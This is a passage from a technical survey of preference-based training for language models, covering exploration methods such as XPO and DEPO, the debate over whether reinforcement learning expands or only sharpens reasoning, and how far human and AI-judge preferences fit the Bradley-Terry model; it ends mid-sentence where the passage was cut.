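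To measure the value of training on the policy's own responses, an experiment could use the same reward model to label an equally large pool of responses from other models, with the same number of candidates per prompt and the same rule for choosing pairs. DP3O doesn't provide this comparison because it trains only on the original pairs. If offline training on this pool matched online training, most of the benefit would come from the reward model. If online training still performed better, the policy's own responses would be the likely reason, and refreshing them at different intervals would show whether they need to be recent.

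Testing the generation-verification gap requires varying the reward's complexity while keeping the reward model's accuracy constant. The ROUGE-L experiment changed both. A simulated judge could apply either a simple rule or a complicated one to responses of the same length, with enough labels for the reward model to reach the same accuracy on each. If online training helped more with the simple rule, simplicity would matter beyond its effect on accuracy. The two-word result could be tested in a similar way, by varying response length while keeping coverage similar. Longer tasks would test another prediction by Swamy and colleagues, that the gap should grow as a task requires more planning.

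Very large datasets would also help, and simulated labels are cheap enough to make them feasible. If DPO falls behind only because a policy takes more pairs to learn than a reward model, the gap should close as pairs accumulate. But Shi and colleagues show that a gap can persist with any number of pairs if the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy. Coverage theory predicts that the source of the responses will also matter, since even a million more pairs would provide little information about the trained policy's responses if the pairs were very different from what it writes.

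## Exploration beyond what the model already writes

Online training can only teach a policy about responses that have been generated. Online DPO, PPO and GRPO get new responses by ordinary sampling, so a response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, however good it is. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration. Deliberate exploration means choosing responses because their labels would be informative, including ones the policy would rarely generate.

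Deliberate exploration needs fresh labels. If a reward model was fitted to old pairs, its score for an unusual response is a guess, and collecting more scores from the same model doesn't correct it. When the labels are fixed, uncertainty about a response is a reason to avoid it, so the offline method χPO penalises a policy for moving towards rare responses. The methods below encourage the policy to try uncertain responses because someone can label them next.

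### A better response that online DPO never samples

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can miss a better response for a very long time. Their example has one prompt and two possible responses, a common one with a reward of 0.5 and a rare one with a reward of 1. The reference model writes the rare response with probability exp(−1/(8β)). Online DPO can choose between only two policies, the reference model and the best policy. When β is 0.05, the best policy writes the rare response more than 99.9% of the time. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, gets a new preference label, and refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far.

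As long as both responses are the common one, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss are equal. The loss is then log 2 for every policy, so training does not move the policy away from the reference model. With probability greater than 1/3, this continues for exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds, and the policy's KL-penalised objective stays at least 1/8 below the best possible value throughout.

| β | Probability of the better response under the reference model | Rounds that can pass without finding it |
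|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | about 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |

The result holds for β below about 0.087, which excludes DPO's usual default of 0.1.

The number of rounds in the table is half the reciprocal of the probability that the reference model writes the better response. It rises as β falls because the proof uses a different reference model for each β. If the reference model wrote the better response 8.2% of the time, online DPO would find it as fast at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.05. β determines how rare a response can be and still be worth learning. Moving all the probability to a response that the reference model writes with probability p incurs a KL penalty of β × log(1/p). In every row of the table this penalty is 1/8, while the reward rises by almost 1/2. When β is small, the best policy can therefore consist of responses that ordinary sampling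 hardly ever produces.

The proof shows that sampling from the current policy doesn't always protect against a poor reference model. Offline DPO also fails on the same example. The proof doesn't show that such reference models are common. The example has one prompt and two candidate policies, so it leaves out generalisation. A network trained on thousands of prompts may become more likely to write a good response before anyone has labelled one like it. Each round in the example is a single pair, while real runs collect thousands of pairs at a time. A delay of six rounds is therefore harmless, but collecting 134,000 labels on one prompt would be wildly impractical.

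### How XPO explores

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two places. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another.
2. A person or an AI judge picks the better response, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. The algorithm refits the policy to all the pairs so far by minimising

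sum of DPO losses + α × sum of log π(ỹ | x)

where each ỹ is a response that the reference model wrote in step 1. Minimising the added term makes those responses less likely, so their probability has to go to other responses. The coefficient α sets how strong this push is.

On its face this is just a penalty on familiar text. It amounts to optimism because of the identity behind DPO. For the best policy under any reward function,

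β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β ρ(y)

and β log Z(x) is also the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach on that prompt. For a response with a given reward, a lower log-ratio therefore implies a higher achievable value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the added term selects the one whose implicit reward promises the most. Acting on the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data is a standard principle in reinforcement learning, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the hypothesis is right, the policy earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the next labels contradict it.

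In the two-response example with β = 0.05, suppose both responses in the first round are the common one. The DPO loss is then the same for both candidate policies, but the added term differs because the log-probability of the common response is −0.09 under the reference model and −7.6 under the other candidate. XPO immediately switches to the other candidate, and in the next round it almost certainly compares the rare response with the common one. If the rare response had been worse, it would have lost most of these comparisons, and the DPO loss would have moved the policy back.

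Taking one response from the reference model also matters in the theory. Xie and colleagues note that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

#### The guarantee and its price

After T rounds, the best policy that XPO has produced falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to

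(V + R) × e^(2R) × √( C × log|Π| / T )

leaving out slowly growing logarithmic factors. Here R is the range of the rewards, V bounds the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C measures how well the best conceivable data distribution would cover all of those policies, instead of how well the reference model covers them. In the two-response example C is at most 2, because a coin toss between the responses covers both. The reference model's own coverage constant at β = 0.01 is about 268,000.

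The formula avoids the factor exp(1/β) that makes online DPO fail, but it contains e^(2R), which is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5. Earlier guarantees under the Bradley-Terry model have a similar factor. Under this model, a response that leads by five points wins 99.3% of the time, so a label provides almost no information about the size of the lead. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the best policy and that the algorithm minimises its loss exactly. The added term makes the loss non-convex, and nobody knows how to minimise it exactly and efficiently in general.

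#### What the experiment tested

Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, with a preference model as the judge, and compared it with iterative DPO under the same settings. The last row of the table shows a public model from the same pipeline, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
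| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9% |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0% |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6% |

XPO leads by about two points on the two chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by three or four points. Generating four times as many responses and keeping only the best and worst worked about as well as XPO.

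The experiment also departed from the theory in several ways. β was 0.1, outside the range of the impossibility result. Both responses came from the current policy, contrary to the algorithm's first step, so the added term acted on the policy's own recent responses. α also fell to zero in the third round. The results are encouraging for a small change to the loss, but the experiment didn't test whether XPO finds responses that passive sampling would miss.

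### Later exploration bonuses

Several groups proposed bonuses similar to XPO's at about the same time, including the one in value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO). Later work found faults in most of these bonuses.

One natural bonus favours reward models that assign a high value to their best policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with a KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the trained policy. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the value without limit but changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. With several other divergences, the bonus works against exploration by favouring responses that the reference model already writes often. This criticism doesn't apply to the term XPO actually uses, because that term acts on the policy's probabilities and not on the rewards. Li and colleagues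 count it as a special case of their own family of bonuses, all of which push harder towards responses that the reference model seldom writes. They apply the bonus only to losing responses, so that it doesn't make the winning ones less likely.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a problem in how these methods choose their pairs. In their example against VPO, the reference model writes three responses, each a third of the time. One has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline, which here is the good response. If the first round misses that response, the exploration bonus favours the two bad ones because they look uncertain, so the policy keeps writing them instead of the good one. But comparing the bad responses with each other doesn't show how either compares with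 the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

Drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO does in theory, fixes that case but causes a different problem when the reference model's responses are very poor. The policy's response then wins nearly every comparison, so the labels don't show which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the comparison response improves along with the policy. Their bound on the total shortfall has no exponential factors, but it grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is meaningless for text, though fine when the responses come from a short list.

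None of these bonuses looks directly at which comparisons the dataset already contains. Data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation (DEPO) does, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe. DEPO averages a frozen model's hidden states over each response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The difference ψ between two responses' vectors represents the pair. With V as a fixed multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs, the uncertainty of a pair is proportional to

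√( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

If the multiple is 1 and ψ has length 1, a pair in a direction that no earlier comparison has covered has an uncertainty of 1. After 99 comparisons in exactly that direction, its uncertainty falls to 0.1. DEPO adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap as a bonus, which keeps the policy from abandoning a kind of response after only a few bad results. To save computation, the implementation evaluates the bonus only on pairs already in the dataset, although untried pairs are the most uncertain.

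Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared four methods over three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. POPO is a 2025 method whose bonus targets the probability of winning instead of the reward.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | Win rate on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 71.8% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 77.4% ± 0.6 | 72.5% ± 0.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 78.4% ± 0.5 | 72.9% ± 0.6 |
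| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 77.6% ± 0.5 | 73.2% ± 0.5 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 78.4% ± 0.4 | 74.1% ± 0.5 |

Passive sampling accounts for 26 of DEPO's 31 points on AlpacaEval. The bonus adds about five, and much less on the other two measures. Li and colleagues' experiments with the same kind of starting model are less favourable to exploration. XPO won 72.4% of comparisons on held-out prompts and VPO won 71.6%, both slightly below iterative DPO's 73.1%. Li and colleagues' own three bonuses reached 74.3% to 75.0%.

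Experiments also contradict the theory on where the two responses should come from. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues paired an earlier policy's response with one from the reference model, the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 92.5% to 91.7%, and the average reward fell from 0.21 to −2.63. The reference model is the weak starting model, so the comparison was probably too easy to be informative, a problem Li and Yan identified.

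If these bonuses work as intended, they should help most where good responses are rare. Li and colleagues tested this with maths problems, removing every training prompt that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct. On MATH500, the bonuses raised this rate from DPO's 89.8% to about 93%. The gains were larger on the harder OlympiadBench, from 57.8% to between 64.6% and 65.8%, and on AIME 2025, from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two problems. DEPO showed the opposite pattern in programming, where it led iterative DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems and only 1.0 on hard ones.

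#### Fewer labels, but not fewer samples

A good exploration method can reduce the number of labels an algorithm needs, but the algorithm must still generate the rare response. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of labels from the number of times an algorithm must sample from a model. They study policies that reweight the reference model according to a fixed set of features. In the worst case, the number of samples is at least the smaller of exp(R/β) and the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. If the reference model writes the best response once in 268,000 attempts, the algorithm may need about that many samples, however few labels it uses.

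XPO's guarantee covers only the number of labels, not the computation needed to minimise the loss, so there is no contradiction. Minimising the loss was trivial in the two-response example only because the example supplied the right answer as one of the two candidates.

Foster and colleagues also prove that methods which explore only by changing the policy's training loss, as XPO does, can't be efficient in both labels and computation, even when coverage is good. Their own algorithm can be, because it does extra work when generating responses, using samples from the reference model to narrow the search before requesting labels. The practical advice is to generate many responses and label them selectively.

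### Choosing which pair to label

The largest published gain from this approach comes from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of spending a budget of preference labels on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters:

- **Offline RLHF** collects all the labels on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy against it.
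- **Periodic RLHF** does the same in stages. After every 400 batches of 64 labels, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models a little after every batch.
- **Information-directed exploration** adds a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to online RLHF and uses it to choose the pairs.

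In all four, the policy learns from the reward model's comparison of two responses. If the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of beating the other, the training signal is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for the other. A penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its recent versions.

Online training with this signal improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, but the policy ended up worse. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the signals above would become +0.35 and −0.25, so the pair as a whole pushes the policy towards what it has written. They don't explain why this works, but it may be because the nudge resembles the supervised terms that counteract likelihood displacement in DPO.

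#### An ensemble that measures uncertainty

A single reward model gives a probability of 50% both when two responses are equally good and when it has too little data to predict which is better. A label is useful only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 extra scoring networks to the reward model's main network. Each adds the outputs of a small network with fixed random weights and a larger one trained on the labels. The trained parts learn to cancel the random differences where there are data, so the 100 scores converge there but still differ elsewhere. The extra networks increase the parameter count by less than 5%.

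For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm computes the probability that one response beats the other under each of the 100 networks, and requests a label for the pair where this probability varies most. If every network gives 50%, the variance is zero, and the pair is known to be evenly matched. If half give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right. Online RLHF also generates 16 responses but picks the pair at random.

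In one published example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would waste a label because both give the same answer.

#### Ten times fewer labels, and perhaps a thousand

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Online RLHF without the uncertainty estimates also did much better than offline RLHF, so the tenfold saving comes from the whole system, not just from how it chooses pairs. A version that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, did better than offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with online RLHF. This fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model makes better use of preference pairs.

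Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving in labels, with one million matching the win rate that offline RLHF would reach with one billion. Nobody has run an experiment at either size. They fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b) to the win rates and extended it, in the offline case to 5,000 times the size of the largest run. Small errors in the fit matter a great deal at that distance. If the offline curve passed through the same point at 200,000 labels but had an exponent b 20% larger, the projected saving would shrink from 1,000-fold to about 240-fold.

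A simulator, rather than people, labelled the responses and evaluated the final policies. It scored both responses in each pair with a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, then drew the label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner's reward model assumes the same formula, so its assumption about how the labels were generated was correct. Its uncertainty estimates could be less useful with human raters whose choices don't fit any single score, because persistent disagreement among the 100 networks might then reflect a wrong assumption that more labels can't correct.

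The baseline is a reward-model method with fixed labels, not DPO. Its policy generates new responses during training, as in PPO, but its labels were all collected on the starting model's responses. The tenfold figure therefore measures the value of collecting labels adaptively, not how far offline DPO lags behind online training. A comparison with DPO on the same 200,000 pairs could give a higher or lower figure.

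### New abilities or sharper old ones

All of this assumes that online training can lead a policy to good responses it hardly ever wrote before. Researchers have long disputed whether ordinary reinforcement learning does this, mostly using maths and programming problems, where a verifier supplies the reward and errors in a learned reward model therefore don't affect the results.

The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% on it but a pass@256 of 92%. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

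Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at small k, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at k = 128. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. The starting models also already gave reasonably high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

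A model can guess a numerical answer with enough attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one correctly reasoned solution. For the trained model, this was true of 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model reasoned validly on five of six clear cases and the trained model on four of six. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the curves there looked much the same.

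Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make a model better at sampling solutions it already had, while imitating a stronger teacher can add new ones. They don't rule out that reinforcement learning could do the same, and they suggest longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns. Their boundary between existing and new solutions also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every text some probability, so it could in principle write any solution. A problem that the starting model solves once in a million attempts counts as unsolved at k = 256, but a method that raised this rate to 10% would be useful even if the solution wasn't strictly new.

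Ordinary training rarely does this, for the same reason as in Xie and colleagues' example. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. In all other groups, every reward is zero, so GRPO's advantages are zero too. Training on easier problems also concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses, as happened when entropy fell in the Meta maths runs, which can make the rare solution even rarer.

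#### What the 2026 results add

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports a small replication that tested Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. The trained model gained 2.1 points at pass@1 and about 4.8 points from pass@4 to pass@16, but the starting model was ahead at pass@64. It concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", although anyone who had stopped at 16 attempts would have concluded the opposite. One checkpoint from one short run is limited evidence for such a general claim.

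That weakens the opposing evidence from *KARL* (2026), which trained GLM 4.5 Air as an agent for knowledge tasks. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts scored higher on average than the starting model's best of 16. The training data left out prompts that the starting model had always failed, yet the trained model solved some problems of that kind. This is impressive, and an agent that acts over many steps may well have more to discover than a model that writes a single solution. However, sharpening can also produce a lead over 16 attempts, so the comparison needs a much larger k.

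Another reply concerns the word "sharpening", which literally means making a model's most likely answers even more likely, without checking whether they are right. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, squaring and rescaling the probabilities moves them to 69% and 31%. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning both to sharpen three models of three to four billion parameters and to train them on a task reward. Sharpening alone was unstable and gave limited gains on maths, while the task reward gave larger and steadier gains. So reinforcement learning on a task reward does more than amplify a model's existing confidence. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding, because such training can favour the right answers a model already writes without adding new ones.

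The clearest increase in pass@256 came from giving the model outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or could not solve. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near this limit. The researchers trained the model to imitate these solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times. They did this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on MATH500 and two years of AIME.

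| Training | Average change in pass@256 from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −0.5 points |
| Teacher's solutions and a curriculum, then reinforcement learning | +9.8 points |

The first row agrees with Yue and colleagues. The second suggests that a little help can be enough, since the teacher covered only about 60 problems and pass@1 also rose. Once a model occasionally solves a hard problem, its groups contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from them. But the new solutions came partly from the teacher, so reinforcement learning alone did not discover them. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

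With an exploration bonus, the model would have to find the first correct solution without a teacher. Results from Li and colleagues on hard maths problems hint that this may be possible, but they are reported as a gain over DPO at 16 attempts and don't include the gain over the starting model at several hundred attempts.

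## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and how far preferences meet it

DPO and the usual reward models of online training both depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, so switching from one to the other doesn't remove its assumptions. The formula makes four:

- Each response to a prompt has one score, whichever response it is up against.
- Preferences contain no cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
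- Log-odds add up along a chain. The log-odds of a probability p are log( p / (1 − p) ), and in this model they equal the difference between two scores. The log-odds that A beats C must therefore equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C.
- All judges share one set of scores, and their disagreements are random variation around it.

Single scores can't represent a cycle of preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. Preferences without cycles can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

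### Adding log-odds along a chain

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the odds that A beats C must be 49 to 9, which is a probability of 49/58, or 84.5%. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give the general formula for any two probabilities p and q:

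P(A beats C) = pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q)

As they point out, this leaves no room for anything specific to A and C as a pair.

If A actually beats C 70% of the time, the model is wrong even though there is no cycle. Statisticians have named several conditions between these two extremes, which Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) set out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. The strictest, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of those two probabilities. The table shows which conditions hold for different probabilities that A beats C, with the other two fixed at 70%.

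| How often A beats C | No cycle | Strong stochastic transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 45% | No | No | No |

The second row is easy to produce. Suppose A is a short answer, B a medium one and C a long one. If 70% of judges prefer short answers and rank them A, B, C, and the other 30% prefer long answers and rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits 70 to 30, even though each judge is consistent. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these splits because under it, disagreement must shrink as the gap between two responses grows, and disagreement caused by a lasting difference in taste doesn't. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C, which gets the order right but all three probabilities wrong.

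Replacing the sigmoid with another curve would hardly help. The Thurstone model is an older alternative that assumes normally distributed variation. If A is preferred to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time, it predicts that A is preferred to C 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% under Bradley-Terry.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the problem to the model's assumptions about judges. In their account, each judge adds a personal bias to a response's shared score and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if these biases are independent across responses and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. In the example, the biases are not independent, since a judge who prefers C to B also prefers B to A.

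### Consistent judges, cyclic majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet described a more serious failure in 1785. Suppose judges fall into three equal groups:

- One third rank the responses A, B, C.
- One third rank them B, C, A.
- One third rank them C, A, B.

Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, although no judge has cyclic preferences. So a cycle in pooled data is not evidence that any individual judge is inconsistent.

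The best Bradley-Terry fit to these judgements gives all three responses the same score, because each wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others and one third with the other, or half overall. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as guessing, while a model that predicted the true two-to-one splits would reach 0.637. Collecting more labels from the same judges doesn't close this gap.

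The scores are equal only if every pair appears equally often. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit gives A a score of 0.13, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.13. A now ranks above C, although two thirds of judges prefer C. When preferences are cyclic, the ranking therefore depends on how often each pair is compared. Spearing and colleagues make the same point with players who always choose rock, paper or scissors. In online training with fresh labels, the policy's own responses determine which pairs the judges see, so the fitted scores can change during training even if nobody's preferences do.

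### Inconsistency within one person

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported the classic evidence that an individual can have cyclic preferences. He offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the one before but a slightly smaller prize. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some people ignored the small difference in chances and took the bigger prize. But they chose the last gamble over the first, because that difference in chances was too large to ignore, which made their preferences cyclic. Judges of text could do something similar if they overlooked small differences in accuracy but not large ones.

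Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed this kind of evidence about four decades later and attributed much of it to noise. Someone whose ranking varies a little between occasions will sometimes make choices that form a cycle, even if they never held a cyclic preference.

Judgements of chatbot responses are noisy enough for this to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses and repeated some comparisons in a later session. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

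An agreement rate of 68% would result if each choice matched a person's usual preference 80% of the time. Suppose such a person has a consistent ranking of three responses and judges each pair once. Their recorded choices would form a cycle 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for one direction plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the other), compared with 25% if they flipped a coin for every pair. A cycle rate of 10% or 15% in human judgements is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, unless the researchers asked each question several times.

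### Cycles in a single AI judge

AI judges are easier to test, because researchers can ask one model about every pair in a set, repeatedly if they like. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses to the AlpacaEval instructions. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since the order often affects which response an AI judge favours. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in judgements of long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measured them in judgements of news summaries from the SummEval dataset.

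| Judge | Material | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval responses | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval responses | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | Summaries | 0.8% to 4.1% |

These rates are not directly comparable between studies, because cycles are more common when the responses are close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was lowest when one model clearly outclassed another and highest when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that of random choice in every case. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the responses apart and relied on its biases instead. A preference for one position contributed to GPT-4-Turbo's cycles but did not explain all of them.

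Cycles can be rare overall and still affect many prompts. In the summary experiment, up to two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, with the highest share in Llama-3.1-70B's judgements of fluency. SummEval has 16 summaries of each document, which make 560 triples, so even a rare event has many chances to happen. Averaging can remove cycles. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, the win rates between 20 models contained none. A leaderboard can therefore be free of cycles even when the individual judgements, which preference training uses, contain them.

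Weaker judges generally have more cycles, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes as a consistent finding of earlier research. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several AI judges with a statistical model, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely each judge's verdicts formed cycles.

A related trend appears when models choose their own tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The trend was weaker when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, and it nearly disappeared on a second set of tasks. Choosing a task also differs from judging a response. Still, the judges in the table are all well behind the best current models, and a stronger judge would probably have lower rates.

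#### Noise or several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question, and repeated each combination several times.

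The researchers then measured how far the answers departed from strong stochastic transitivity, and did the same for answers simulated from a single noisy ranking. The real answers departed further in nearly every case. The departures remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

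The proposed explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent, as if one judge contained Condorcet's three groups. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models often predicted held-out pairs better than a single one. The pattern also appeared on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. On such questions, the extra rankings reflect confusion about particular items rather than differing values.

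This can't be the whole explanation, because a single ranking best fit Gemma 4 31B's answers on the moral dilemmas, yet those answers also departed from strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise allowed. The researchers acknowledge that errors correlated between items could look like several rankings. But their results weaken the distinction between one judge and many, since labels from a single AI judge can have the same structure as labels from a divided crowd. Using one judge therefore doesn't guarantee one set of scores.

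### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators of preference datasets often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five human annotators each. In 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group from the general public judged the same 209 pairs as better, worse or equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other didn't.

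None of this contradicts the Bradley-Terry model by itself. If two responses have similar scores, the model predicts that judges will split almost evenly. The assumption of one shared set of scores would fail if the same people kept disagreeing in the same direction, but a rate of disagreement doesn't show whether they do.

The Moral Machine data show this pattern more clearly. They come from a large online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to the human answers and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest gave priority to saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second was nearly the reverse, favouring doctors and executives. An average of the two would describe neither group of respondents well.

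It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary chatbot responses, because the survey used dilemmas meant to divide people. Most people would agree that a correct answer to a factual question is better than a wrong one. It is reasonable to assume shared taste for many prompts, but not for requests about politics, ethics or style. Most preference datasets contain both kinds of prompt.

### When cycles become nearly certain

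Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They first prove that, if there are no exact ties, a score that ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This result applies to any reward model, whatever curve it uses to turn scores into probabilities.

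They then ask how often cycles occur. Each of m judges ranks n responses, and the majority of those m judges decides each pair. For any panel of at least three judges, the researchers prove that

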